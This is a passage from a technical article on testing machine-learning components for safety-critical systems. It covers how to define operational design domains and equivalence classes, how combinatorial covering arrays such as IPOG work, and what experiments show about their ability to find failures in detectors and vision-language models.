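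Fixing the previous advisory and the other aircraft's vertical speed at one value each reduces the number to 192,000. The next reduction comes from physics. The pilot's own aircraft can change height by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second, and a near-collision means coming within 100 feet vertically. If the other aircraft flies level and t seconds remain, a near-collision is possible only when the height difference is at most

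100 + 53t feet

With ten seconds left, this is about 630 feet, so the model can drop every larger difference. Stefani and colleagues also remove encounters where the aircraft are moving apart vertically. This leaves 76,416 combinations.

The paper states that the procedure discards no safety-relevant combination. This is convincing for the height limit, but less so for the other cuts. Fixing the other aircraft's vertical speed removes every encounter in which it climbs or descends. Two aircraft that are moving apart can also start to converge when one changes course, which VerticalCAS advises pilots to do. A faulty network could issue a climb advisory to a descending pilot, sending them back towards the aircraft above, and no test drawn from the reduced model's classes would reveal this.

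### The same-class assumption

Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered once one test falls into it, but they stress that this does not show correct behaviour there. To conclude more from a coverage figure, a tester has to assume that the component behaves alike in all situations of the same class, so that a pass in one can count for the others.

In conventional code, there can be a good reason to divide operating conditions into classes. If a program contains the line `if visibility < 200`, every visibility below 200 metres takes the same branch. A neural network has no such branch, so the class boundaries come from the words the tester uses to describe the conditions, and the network's behaviour may change elsewhere.

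"Fog" is a good example. Meteorologists use the word for any visibility below 1,000 metres, and in dense fog visibility can be 100 metres. By a standard approximation, the contrast between an object and its background fades exponentially with distance and is down to 5% at the limit of visibility. The share that remains at distance d with visibility V is then

0.05^(d/V)

A pedestrian 100 metres away keeps 74% of their contrast in the thin fog and 5% in the dense fog. If the tester judges contrast by the pedestrian's coat, both images belong to the same class.

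Suppose the detector misses 1% of pedestrians in thin fog and 60% in dense fog, and one fog image in ten shows dense fog. A single random test passes 93% of the time, and the class counts as covered. A few hundred random tests would show a miss rate of about 7%, which is right for the class as a whole but far too low for dense fog. If the tester took all the images on one misty morning, even the estimate for the whole class would be wrong.

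When a class contains both passes and failures, the usual remedy is to divide it. The tester can sort the results by a measurable property, such as visibility. If the failures cluster below 250 metres, that is a sensible place to divide "fog" into thin and dense. Weather then has four values instead of three, and the number of classes rises from 81 to 108. Stefani and colleagues recommend smaller bins where a parameter has more influence on safety. They also warn that merging related conditions, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, can hide differences, and suggest temporarily splitting them again to check.

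According to the documentation of *CODEX*, a data-coverage tool from the Virginia Tech National Security Institute, bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of samples, but bins based on meaning are likely to be best. Bins with equal numbers of samples would work badly for fog, because dense fog is so rare in ordinary driving data that it would share a bin with much thinner fog.

Dividing the operating conditions into finer classes never makes it exactly true that a network behaves the same way throughout a class. AlexNet recognised a school bus in one image but labelled an altered copy an ostrich, even though both images would have the same value for every condition on any tester's list. Retraining can also move the point at which a detector starts to fail, so a class boundary at 250 metres may suit one version of the network but not the next.

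### Finding out which conditions matter

Every additional condition with three values triples the number of classes, so testers need a reason to include it. One way to find a reason is to start from the sensors. *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles* uses a UN regulation under which a car with automated lane keeping must have a detection range of at least 150 metres ahead at 130 km/h. In a simulator, the camera could detect a vehicle at 204.8 metres by day but only 135.0 metres at night. A car with only this camera therefore should not drive at 130 km/h at night, so light should be included as a condition. Adding lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, raised the night range to 193.4 metres, which is enough to include night driving at that speed in the ODD.

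This works for conditions whose physical effects are well understood. A learned component may also depend on conditions that have little to do with the range of its sensors. Finding those conditions requires experiments on the component itself.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Lanus, Lee and Freeman, 2024) reports such an experiment on RarePlanes, a public collection of satellite images with labelled aircraft. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* (Lanus and Freeman) describes the design. The researchers built one test set containing every combination of values they were studying. They then removed one combination from the training data, trained a detector from scratch, and compared its results on test images with and without that combination. They repeated this for the other combinations,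 keeping the amount of training data, the architecture and the training settings constant. In a control comparison that left nothing out of training, they found no significant difference.

The table gives their p-values, each the probability of a difference at least that large if the omission had no effect. Precision is the share of reported aircraft that were real, and recall is the share of real aircraft that the detector found.

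| Condition with values left out of training | p-value for precision | p-value for recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Biome (type of landscape, such as desert) | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Viewing angle | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

At the usual threshold of 0.05, biome, hour of day and resolution affected both measures, season affected only recall, and viewing angle affected neither. With ten comparisons, however, one or two results below 0.05 could easily be due to chance. A cautious correction divides the threshold by ten, to 0.005, and only biome and hour of day remain below it.

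Even those p-values may be too low. According to AWS's *RarePlanes* page, the real images come from 253 satellite scenes. Images cut from the same scene share its biome, hour and season, so they are not independent evidence about these conditions. The p-values also do not measure the size of an effect, and the result for viewing angle does not rule out a small effect, or a large one at angles steeper than any in the collection.

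For the obstacle detector, the experiment would identify conditions in which a gap in the training data worsens its performance. It would not necessarily identify conditions that stay difficult however many examples the network is trained on, as dense fog does for any camera. Testers can find those by comparing the finished detector's results across values. This takes much less computation than the leave-out experiment, which requires training a new network for every omission.

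### Deriving the conditions from recorded data

Experts may know the range of each condition without knowing which combinations occur. Engineers have mapped the limits on some combinations in detail for aircraft, but for many other systems nobody has. The flight envelope in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023), for example, is an irregular hexagon of allowed altitude and speed combinations, which separate limits on altitude and speed could not describe.

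Christensen and colleagues try to recover it from recordings. Each recorded situation becomes a point in a space with one dimension per condition. A new situation gets a score from each point, close to 1 if it is nearby and close to 0 if it is far away. The score falls along a bell curve, so it is 0.61 at a distance of one width and 0.14 at two. The method uses wide curves where recordings are dense and narrow ones around isolated recordings. It then combines the scores a₁, a₂, … into a total:

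a = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…

A situation one width away from two recordings has a total of about 0.85. A situation belongs to the derived ODD if its total reaches a threshold, which the researchers chose using recordings they had set aside. In their main test, they set the threshold so that the ODD would wrongly exclude no more than about 10% of future situations like the recorded ones.

The method was tested on vertical and horizontal collision avoidance, using 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states respectively. The true ODD was known in both cases, so the results could be checked on a million new points for each. More than 99% of the points that the method placed inside the ODD belonged there. But at the chosen threshold, it found only 59% of the points in the true vertical ODD and 46% of those in the horizontal one. Even the most lenient threshold raised these figures to only 63% and 66%,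 because the recordings did not cover large parts of the true ODD.

A cruder method, which stretches a tight boundary around all the data, is more prone to the opposite error of including regions without data. Christensen and colleagues removed a region from the vertical data and checked whether each method would wrongly include it. The cruder method included 55% of the test points from that region, while their own included 4%.

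Situations missing from the derived operational design domain (ODD) are dangerous if engineers use the ODD only as a list of what to test, because rare situations go untested but still occur in operation. If a runtime monitor keeps the system inside the ODD, the omissions instead reduce availability, because the system stops in situations it could have handled.

Experts can list a condition before anyone has recorded it, and can exclude one that is common but unsafe. The data-driven method can do neither, because it bases the ODD on where recordings are dense. A dangerous situation that drivers meet every day therefore stays inside the ODD, so Christensen and colleagues present the method as a supplement to expert lists. It seems most useful for finding combinations that the experts wrongly ruled out, but it can't add a dimension that nobody recorded.

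### Conditions nobody listed

In an earlier concept paper for OpenODD, ASAM accepts that no list of conditions can be exhaustive. An ODD can be complete only relative to a chosen taxonomy, meaning that it marks everything in the taxonomy as inside or outside. If the designers forget to mark "smoke", a default can put it outside the ODD, but only if "smoke" is in the taxonomy.

The obstacle detector's table includes fog but not sun glare or airborne dust, though all three figured in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating. Suppose testers cover all 81 classes with images free of glare and report 100% coverage. If someone then adds glare as a condition with the values "yes" and "no", there are 162 classes, and the same tests of the same detector cover 50%. Nobody can correct the 100% figure in advance, because that would require knowing how many conditions are missing.

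Accidents reveal some missing conditions. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, cite a crash in which a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky, which is a good reason to include contrast in the table. Test results can reveal other conditions before an accident happens. Lanus and Freeman point out that a deterministic model may give different outputs for inputs that differ in "unmeasured ways". If the detector passes some tests in a class and fails others for no apparent reason, the cause may be a condition that nobody wrote down. But the results can reveal a missing condition only if the tests happened to include it. If the sun was behind the camera in every test image, the results won't show how glare affects the detector.

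## Covering combinations of conditions

The obstacle detector's four three-valued conditions give 81 classes, but 20 such conditions would give 3,486,784,401. In *A Dependency-based Combinatorial Approach for Reducing Effort for Scenario-based Safety Analysis* (2021), Madala, Do and Avalos-Gonzalez took twelve driving factors, such as climate, time of day and road shape, from the automotive safety standard ISO 21448. The values of these factors can be combined in 169,554,739,200 ways. Testing every combination at one test per second would take more than 5,000 years.

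Combinatorial testing covers every combination of values for any small number of conditions, such as any two, rather than every class. This takes far fewer tests because each test covers many pairs at once. For example, a single image taken in fog at dusk with a wet lens and low contrast covers six pairs, including fog with dusk and a wet lens with low contrast.

### Nine tests for the obstacle detector

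If any combination can occur, nine tests cover every pair of values in the detector's table:

| Test | Weather | Light | Lens | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | clear | day | clean | low |
| 2 | clear | dusk | wet | medium |
| 3 | clear | night | dirty | high |
| 4 | rain | day | wet | high |
| 5 | rain | dusk | dirty | low |
| 6 | rain | night | clean | medium |
| 7 | fog | day | dirty | medium |
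| 8 | fog | dusk | clean | high |
| 9 | fog | night | wet | low |

There are six ways to choose two of the four conditions, and each choice has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of values, which makes 54 pairs. The three day tests (1, 4 and 7) have low, high and medium contrast, and the dusk tests and the night tests also have one of each, so the set covers every combination of light and contrast. The other five choices work the same way. Each of the nine tests covers six pairs, for a total of 54, so no pair appears twice and no smaller set could cover them all.

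A covering array of strength t is a set of tests that contains every combination of values of any t conditions. This one has strength two. Its t-way coverage, the share of t-condition combinations that appear in at least one test, is 100% for pairs, about 33% for triples (36 of 108), and about 11% for full combinations (9 of 81).

If the detector misses every obstacle when there is fog and the lens is dirty, test 7 will reveal the fault. If it misses them only when it is also night, all nine tests pass, because none combines fog, night and a dirty lens. A fault that needs three particular values has one chance in three of showing up in an array like this, and a fault that needs four has one chance in nine. Covering all the triples takes 27 tests, and all combinations of four conditions take the full 81.

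### Building larger arrays

The savings grow with the number of conditions. *On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) lists the smallest possible arrays for covering pairs of three-valued conditions. Five conditions need 11 tests, while ten conditions, which have 59,049 classes, need only 14. Mathematicians know the minimum only in some cases, so testers usually use a program that finds a small array but does not guarantee that it is the smallest.

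One widely used algorithm is IPOG, which Lei, Kacker and colleagues introduced in *IPOG* (2007). It adds one condition at a time:

1. List every combination of values of the first t conditions. Each is a test.
2. Take the next condition and give each existing test a value for it, choosing the value that covers the most combinations still missing. This is "horizontal growth".
3. If combinations are still missing, fit them into tests that have a value left open, or add new tests. This is "vertical growth".
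4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every condition is in the array.

A small example in NIST's *Pairwise Testing and Beyond*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, shows the two kinds of growth. In terms of the detector, take two kinds of weather (clear and fog), two of light (day and night) and all three states of the lens. For pairs, IPOG starts with the four combinations of weather and light. Horizontal growth then adds the lens:

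```
clear  day    clean
clear  night  wet
fog    day    dirty
fog    night  clean
```

The last test gets a clean lens because this covers two new pairs, fog with clean and night with clean, while a wet or dirty lens would cover only one. Four pairs are still missing. Vertical growth adds a test for fog with a wet lens and leaves the light unspecified. Setting the light to day also covers the missing pair of day and a wet lens. Another test, with clear weather, night and a dirty lens, covers the last two pairs. The array has six tests, which is the minimum, since there are six pairs of weather and lens values and each test covers only one of them.

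IPOG never revises a value it has chosen, so an unlucky choice early on can cost extra tests later. In return it is fast enough for large problems. Lei and colleagues ran it on ten conditions with five values each, which have 9,765,625 full combinations:

| Strength (t) | Tests |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 48 |
| 3 | 308 |
| 4 | 1,843 |
| 5 | 10,119 |
| 6 | 50,920 |

For n conditions with v values each, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to

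vᵗ log n

Adding conditions therefore requires relatively few extra tests. At strength four, going from 5 conditions to 15 raised the number of tests from 784 to 2,497. Dividing conditions more finely can add far more. With ten conditions at the same strength, going from two values each to ten raised the number from 46 to 28,985, which is a reason to use finer bins sparingly.

### Leaving out impossible combinations

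The two rules in the detector's test model exclude rain with a clean lens, which is impossible, and fog at night, which is outside the operational design domain. Test 6 in the nine-test array breaks the first rule and test 9 breaks the second. Deleting both tests would leave ten allowed pairs untested, such as rain at night. *A Survey of Constrained Combinatorial Testing* (2019) warns that ignoring such rules produces many invalid tests and makes the method less effective than people expect.

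The generator has to apply the rules while it builds the array. They leave 52 pairs, and ten tests can cover them:

| Test | Weather | Light | Lens | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | clear | day | clean | high |
| 2 | clear | dusk | wet | high |
| 3 | clear | night | clean | low |
| 4 | clear | night | dirty | medium |
| 5 | rain | day | wet | medium |
| 6 | rain | dusk | dirty | low |
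| 7 | rain | night | wet | high |
| 8 | fog | day | wet | low |
| 9 | fog | day | dirty | high |
| 10 | fog | dusk | clean | medium |

The rules leave fewer pairs to cover, but covering them takes more tests because the rules also limit which pairs can share a test. Nine tests are too few, because each kind of weather would get exactly three, one for each level of contrast. Clear weather and rain would each have one test at night and fog would have none. That makes two night tests, but covering night with every level of contrast takes three.

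Rules can also combine to forbid pairs that no single rule mentions. If a further rule stated that high contrast occurs only with a clean lens, for example, rain could never occur with high contrast. Some generators find such consequences by using a constraint solver to check whether a half-finished test can still be completed. Others derive a list of forbidden combinations and check each test against it. *Constraint Handling In Combinatorial Test Generation* (Kacker, Kuhn and Lei, 2015) compared a generator of the second kind with a solver-based one on 35 systems. The generator that used a list was faster, by up to about 100 times on some large systems.

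Neither method checks whether a rule is true. If an engineer wrongly declares a combination impossible, the generator will never produce it, and the coverage figure will still be 100%. Engineers still need to test separately whether the vehicle detects fog at night and stops.

### The argument for stopping at six

Covering pairs is enough only if no fault needs three or more particular values to cause a failure. Between 1999 and 2004, NIST researchers studied how many values it took to trigger real software failures. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 329 error reports on a NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data, and counted the conditions each failure required. For example, a microwave oven failure that occurs only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes requires two conditions.

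Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010) combined these results with those of five other studies in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*. The table gives the percentage of failures triggered by no more than the stated number of conditions. A dash means the study did not report a figure or the percentage had already reached 100%.

| System | 1 | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
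| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | – | – |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | – | – |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | – |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | – | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | – |

Covering all pairs of conditions would have triggered 97% of the medical device failures but only 53% of those in the collision avoidance software. No failure in any of the studies needed more than six conditions. A 2019 tutorial from SBA Research, an Austrian research centre, adds data from the MySQL database and the NeoKylin operating system, among others, and also reports no failure that needed more than six.

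NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. If no failure depends on more than t conditions, a covering array of strength t contains every combination that can trigger one. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* therefore describes testing all four-way to six-way combinations as "effectively exhaustive", though it says this cannot guarantee finding every defect. The argument also holds only if each condition has a small set of discrete values. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo add that it may not work for software whose behaviour depends on complex sequences of events, which could include a detector that tracks objects from frame to frame.

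The evidence for a limit of exactly six is weaker than the table suggests. Only 109 of the 342 medical device recalls contained enough information to count the conditions. Failures that need many conditions are harder to reproduce and describe, so they may be more common among the recalls that the researchers had to leave out. The studies also include only failures that somebody noticed, except for the collision avoidance study, in which researchers planted the errors. On the other hand, some of the highest counts may be too high, because the researchers counted a condition whenever a browser or server report did not make clear whether it was necessary. In *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, Kuhn calls the data "certainly not conclusive". The data are much better evidence that most failures need few conditions than that no failure needs more than six.

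One possible explanation is that programmers rarely write complicated decisions. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei report that of 7,685 `if` and `while` expressions in avionics software, 74% contained one variable and 98% contained three or fewer. A neural network has no such expressions, and all the failure counts come from conventional software, so the counts don't show whether learned components follow the rule.

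NIST nevertheless applies it to driving. NIST's *Autonomous Systems* attributes the fatal 2016 crash of a Tesla into a white truck to a "very rare four-factor combination": the truck's colour, the bright sky behind it, its height and its angle to the car. If testers had given each factor three values, a nine-test array for pairs would have had one chance in nine of including the fatal combination, while an array of strength four would have included it. But testers would first have had to think of all four factors. Fewer factors might also have been enough to cause the crash, such as a white truck against a bright sky. NIST identified the four after the crash and cites no experiment that changed them one at a time to check whether all were necessary.

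Madala and colleagues instead work out which conditions influence each other in the world and set t to the size of the largest group. In their example, weather affects the state of the road but neither affects the time of day, so they set t to two, which reduces 36 combinations to 12. This is risky for a camera. Night doesn't cause rain or puddles, but the three together may produce reflections that hide a pedestrian, and the 12 tests might not include that combination.

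### Measuring the coverage of existing tests

Testers can also calculate t-way coverage for tests that they chose in some other way. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes 7,489 tests that engineers wrote for spacecraft software with 82 variables. According to NIST, the tests covered 94% of the pairs of values, 83% of the triples and 54% of the five-way combinations. Kuhn and colleagues also give a lower figure of 82% for pairs, because this second measure counts two variables as covered only if every combination of their values appears. Anyone comparing coverage figures has to check which measure each figure uses.

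Both measures count a combination as covered after a single test, but one test is weak evidence that a learned component works reliably under those conditions. If the detector misses 7% of pedestrians in fog, one random fog image will usually not reveal the problem, but 30 independent images have an 89% chance of including at least one miss.

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka (2018) therefore let testers require more images of the combinations that matter most. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* calls the measure k-projection coverage, because it looks at k of the conditions at a time and ignores the rest. Experts give each value a whole-number weight. The weight w(c) of a combination c is normally the product of the weights of its values, and it is also the number of images that the combination needs. If n(c) is the number of images that contain the combination,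 then

coverage = Σ min(n(c), w(c)) / Σ w(c)

Both sums run over all possible combinations of values of any k conditions. The minimum prevents extra images of one combination from making up for missing images of another. If all weights are 1, the formula gives ordinary t-way coverage with t = k.

Cheng and colleagues give an example with three conditions, which could be the detector's weather, light and lens. There are six images, and every value has a weight of 2:

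| Images | Weather | Light | Lens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | fog | day | dirty |
| 2 | rain | dusk | wet |
| 1 | clear | night | clean |

For k = 1, each value needs two images. Fog has three images, but only two count towards coverage. Rain has two and clear weather has one, so weather scores 5 out of 6. Light and lens give the same result, so the total coverage is 15/18, or 83%. For k = 2, each pair of values needs 2 × 2 = 4 images. Weather and light together have nine pairs of values and so need 36 images, but only six count. The other two combinations of conditions give the same result, so the total coverage falls to 18/108, or 17%.

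Unequal weights show where a test set has too few images. If fog has a weight of 3, a dirty lens 2 and everything else 1, the combination of fog and a dirty lens needs six images. The pairs together need 83 images instead of 54, and the nine-test array, which covered every pair once, reaches only 65% coverage. Cheng and colleagues leave the choice of weights to experts. The weights express importance and need not match how often a combination occurs on the road, so the coverage figure is not an estimate of the failure rate.

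Covering every class takes exponentially many tests because each image belongs to only one class. With n conditions of m values each, there are mⁿ classes, and a complete test set needs at least that many images. The number of combinations of k conditions is only

C(n, k) × mᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n conditions. If the largest weight of any value is β, each combination needs at most βᵏ images. Even if testers took a separate image for every requirement, C(n, k) × mᵏ × βᵏ images would be enough. For a fixed k, this is a polynomial in n, m and β.

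Twenty conditions with three values each give 3,486,784,401 classes, but only 1,710 pairs of values and 30,780 triples. (The paper gives 10,260 triples, which is an arithmetic error.) Doubling the number of conditions to 40 squares the number of classes but raises the number of pairs only to 7,020. Covering every pair takes fewer tests than there are pairs, because one image of 20 conditions covers 190 of them.

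Finding the smallest set of additional tests is harder. Cheng and colleagues prove that even deciding whether one new test can raise three-way coverage by a given amount is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Their program repeatedly uses an optimiser to find and add the test that fills the most gaps. They tried it on six conditions for a camera that detects the car ahead. Starting from five images, the program needed six more to cover every possible pair, and a driving simulator helped to produce them. They report the rise in coverage but not whether the new images revealed any failures.

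### Planning image sets and finding gaps

In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch (2020) applied covering arrays to whole image collections. They used ten conditions to describe a scene in which a child crosses the road in front of a car, including time of day, fog, the state of the street and the child's contrast with the background. These conditions have 11,520 combinations, or 9,216 under the rule that wet and icy streets always reflect light. PICT, an open-source generator from Microsoft, covered all pairs with 21 tests. At least 20 are necessary, because the five street states and four times of day alone form 20 pairs. Covering all triples took 73 tests, and covering all six-way combinations took 1,224.

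The researchers then compared the array with random choice, which stood in for driving around without a plan. Over 100 trials, 21 random tests missed an average of about 28 of the roughly 320 pairs, and 50 tests still missed about three. With 100 tests, coverage was usually complete, so the array covers the pairs with about a fifth as many tests. That saving matters if each test is a drive in particular weather, but much less in a simulator, where 100 random tests are easy to run and also cover many triples that the array's 21 tests miss. Real driving would cover fewer pairs than the random tests did, because it rarely meets fog or ice.

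An image collection has to grow when engineers discover a new condition. Gladisch and colleagues modeled roads and lanes with 15 conditions, which gave 1.8 trillion combinations. They covered all pairs of values with 420 tests, then added road friction as a new condition with four values. If all the existing tests had normal friction, covering the new pairs took 63 more tests. When the researchers gave the existing tests random friction values, nine out of ten trials needed no new tests and the other needed one. Testers can therefore save work later by varying conditions that their model does not yet include, provided they record the values.

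To look for gaps in public datasets, the team examined Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in which people have labelled the objects. It lacked detailed records of conditions, so the researchers treated each of 34 labels, such as "bus" or "tunnel", as a condition that is either present or absent. This gives 2,244 pairs, which 13 well-chosen images could cover in principle. The 2,307 training images they analysed covered 89.8% of the pairs, and the 464 validation images covered 82.9%.

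Most of the gaps in the training images are harmless. About 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs arise because three labels had the same value in every image. One of these labels is for the recording car itself, and an obstacle detector hardly needs an image in which that car is absent. The validation images had a more serious gap. None of them showed a tunnel, so a developer could not use them to check how well a detector works in tunnels.

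A larger dataset from Audi, with 10,557 images and 38 labels, covered 96.4% of its pairs. Every label appeared at least once, and the labels with the most missing pairs included speed bumps and "rain dirt". For both datasets, the analysis recorded only which objects were in each image, so coverage could be high even if no image showed fog.

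## How well combination tests find the failures of learned models

Few experiments on learned components have checked whether tests with high coverage reveal more failures than the same number of other tests. The closest early experiment used simulated cars.

### Emergency braking in a simulator

In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) tested two prototypes of an automatic emergency braking system, each with a module that detects objects ahead and a function that controls the brakes. The paper does not state whether the detection module is learned, so the experiment is better evidence about testing obstacle detection than about testing learned models.

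The researchers took their conditions from the test protocols of Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars. The conditions include the number of other vehicles and pedestrians, their speeds and their positions. A test failed if the car hit something. The researchers distinguished five types of crash: a collision with the vehicle ahead, and frontal and side collisions with each of two pedestrians.

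The study compared covering arrays of strength two and three with random tests and with a search algorithm that keeps and recombines the scenarios that came closest to a crash. It ran the random and search methods ten times each, and the table gives their average number of crashes per run.

| Method | Tests per run | Crashes, system 1 | Crash types, system 1 | Crashes, system 2 | Crash types, system 2 |
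| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 978 | 39 | 2–4 | 34 | 3–4 |
| Search | about 1,000 | 198 | 2–5 | 397 | 3–4 |
| Two-way array | 978 | 36 | 4 | 77 | 5 |
| Three-way array | 21,418 | 1,851 | 5 | 1,898 | 5 |

Only the three-way array found all five crash types on both systems, but it had 22 times as many tests as the two-way array. On system 1, the two-way array missed collisions with the vehicle ahead. The three-way array found two of these in 21,418 tests, and the random runs found one in 9,780, about the same rate. At the random runs' rate, 21,418 random tests would have an 89% chance of finding at least one. That rate is very uncertain because it rests on a single crash, but the number of tests alone could explain the three-way array's success here.

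System 2 provides better evidence for combination tests. The two-way array found one frontal collision with the second pedestrian, and the three-way array found 286. The ten random runs and ten search runs found none in more than 19,000 tests. Klück and colleagues say the arrays produced a different pattern of crashes because they cover the input space evenly. The search algorithm tends to concentrate on crashes that are easy to find, which explains why it found many crashes but few types.

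The crash types only roughly measure what a method finds. A collision counts as frontal or side depending on which side of the pedestrian's bounding box the car strikes, so two types can have the same cause. The conditions describe only moving objects, not weather, light or road layout, and the researchers did not check the simulator against real driving.

### A complete grid of joint changes

Finding out how many failures a test set missed requires running all the tests it left out. Wan and Wang (2026) did this in *M3-Test* for four vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. Two are versions of Qwen, a family of open models.

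They altered the image in five ways (blur, noise, compression, brightness and contrast) and the question in five ways (typing errors, neighbouring keys, confusions between similar-looking characters such as "l" and "1", spacing or punctuation, and capital letters). Each kind of change had four strengths, giving 20 altered versions of each image and 20 of each question, which combine in 400 ways. Testing four models on 1,500 questions, including versions with only one input altered or neither, required 2.6 million answers.

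Wan and Wang then kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in the original version and under all 40 single changes. An engineer who tested one change at a time would have accepted the model on these. The results for the Qwen models were:

| | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions that passed every single-change test | 540 | 658 |
| Joint tests that failed | 0.51% | 0.42% |
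| Questions that failed at least one joint test | 28.7% | 25.8% |

In one example, neither a slight blur nor a few confused characters in the question changed the answer "black" on its own, but together they changed it to "brown".

Qwen2.5-VL's 1,111 joint-test failures clustered in only 155 of the 540 questions, averaging about seven per affected question. If the failures had been spread at random, 87% of the questions would have had at least one. Some questions are evidently more fragile than others, even though all of them looked equally safe when the changes were tested one at a time.

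The other models gave similar or worse results. LLaVA failed at least one joint test on 21% of the questions for which it had passed every single-change test. BLIP-2 did so on 61%, though only 145 questions qualified for it.

Some of these failures could be mistakes by the oracle, which was partly another language model. Wan and Wang reviewed 71 of the failures by hand and confirmed 57. They also reran every joint failure of the Qwen models, and about 90% failed again, compared with fewer than 1% of a matched set of tests that had originally passed. Two annotators checked 300 altered questions and found that all had kept their meaning. Measurement errors therefore explain some individual failures but not the overall result.

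The experiment matters for safety because it shows directly that a learned model can pass every test of a single change and fail when two of those changes coincide. However, answering questions about photographs is not a safety-critical task, and typing errors in questions do not apply to an obstacle detector. The four models are also small, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may fail less often.

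### Finding the failures with 25 tests

Once they had the complete grid of results, Wan and Wang could count the failures that any smaller set of tests would have found. They treated the kind and strength of the image change and the kind and strength of the text change as four separate conditions. Covering every pair of values from different conditions takes 25 tests, since the five kinds of image change and five kinds of text change alone form 5 × 5 = 25 pairs. The table gives the share of affected questions (those with at least one joint failure) that different sets of 25 tests would have caught.

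| How the 25 tests were chosen | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 43% | 44% |
| Pairwise covering array (average of 64 arrays) | 53% | 57% |
| Strongest changes first | 65% | 68% |
| In an order learned from the other three models | 80% | 80% |

Pairwise arrays did better than chance, by about 10 points for one model and 13 for the other. Testing the strongest changes first did better still, beating even the best of the 64 arrays for every model. The arrays did worse because many failures depend on all four conditions, such as blur at strength 1 with character confusion at strength 2. An array with 25 of the 400 settings has a 1 in 16 chance of containing any particular setting. An array covering every four-way combination would be certain to include it, but would take all 400 tests.

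Testing only at full strength is not enough either, because a model that copes with a strong change can fail on a weaker one. Among the questions that passed all 25 combinations of the strongest image and text changes, 14% for Qwen2.5-VL and 11% for Qwen3-VL failed elsewhere in the grid. A stronger change does not always contain the weaker one. A stronger typing-error setting makes more errors but may put them in different words, and a stronger brightness setting may darken the picture where a weaker one lightened it. Fog and rain have a similar problem, because heavier rain on a lens leaves drops in different places.

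The best order ranked the 400 combinations by how often each had failed on the other models, using different images. With only ten tests per question, it found about 70% of the affected questions, compared with about 30% for the strongest changes. This suggests that different models share many weak spots. The drawback is that collecting the other models' results took between 327,000 and 420,000 runs. A company that already has complete results for earlier versions of its detector would need almost no extra runs to produce this order.

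These comparisons favor covering arrays in one respect, because Wan and Wang replayed the whole array on every question. A tester who uses an array to plan an image collection may take just one image per test. At Qwen2.5-VL's average failure rate of 0.51%, 25 joint tests on 25 different questions would have about a 12% chance of revealing any failure.

### Predicting joint effects from simpler tests

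If testing every combination is impractical, a tester can try to predict the results. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) presents a tool that measures how well a model performs with one or two changes to its input and estimates how well it would perform with three or four.

The simplest prediction assumes that the changes act independently. Suppose a model is right on 90% of images with reduced contrast, 80% of images at a different scale and 70% of blurred images. If each change causes errors without regard to the others, the share of correct answers under all three is

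0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

To check the assumption, the tester runs the pairs. For contrast and scale together, independence predicts 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The measured share will differ slightly by chance, so the paper proposes a chi-squared test, which adds up the differences over all the combinations tested:

χ² = Σ (measured − predicted)² / (predicted × (1 − predicted) / N)

N is the number of images in each test. With 1,000 images, a measured share of 0.70 adds about 2 to the total, but a share of 0.60 adds about 71. A total much larger than the number of combinations means at least some of the changes interact. If the pairs look independent, the tester can estimate the results for triples by multiplication instead of testing them.

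The product counts a model's errors on unaltered images twice. One object detector for driving scenes in the experiments was 82.2% accurate on unaltered images. Two changes with no effect would each leave its accuracy at 82.2%, but the formula would predict 67.6% for the pair. Dividing every score by the accuracy on unaltered images first would remove this error. A second error is harder to remove. The images that fail under blur are often the same difficult images that fail under low contrast, and the product is then too low.

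For their main results, Arif and colleagues train a random forest, an average of many decision trees, on the results of tests with up to two changes, rather than relying on independence. With three kinds of change and five levels of severity for each, there are 216 tests. Their tool runs the 91 that involve at most two changes and predicts the results of the other 125. It also stops a test early once the score has settled. On four image tasks and one language task, the error in the average score was below 7%, and the tool needed about 60–80% fewer model runs than the full set of tests.

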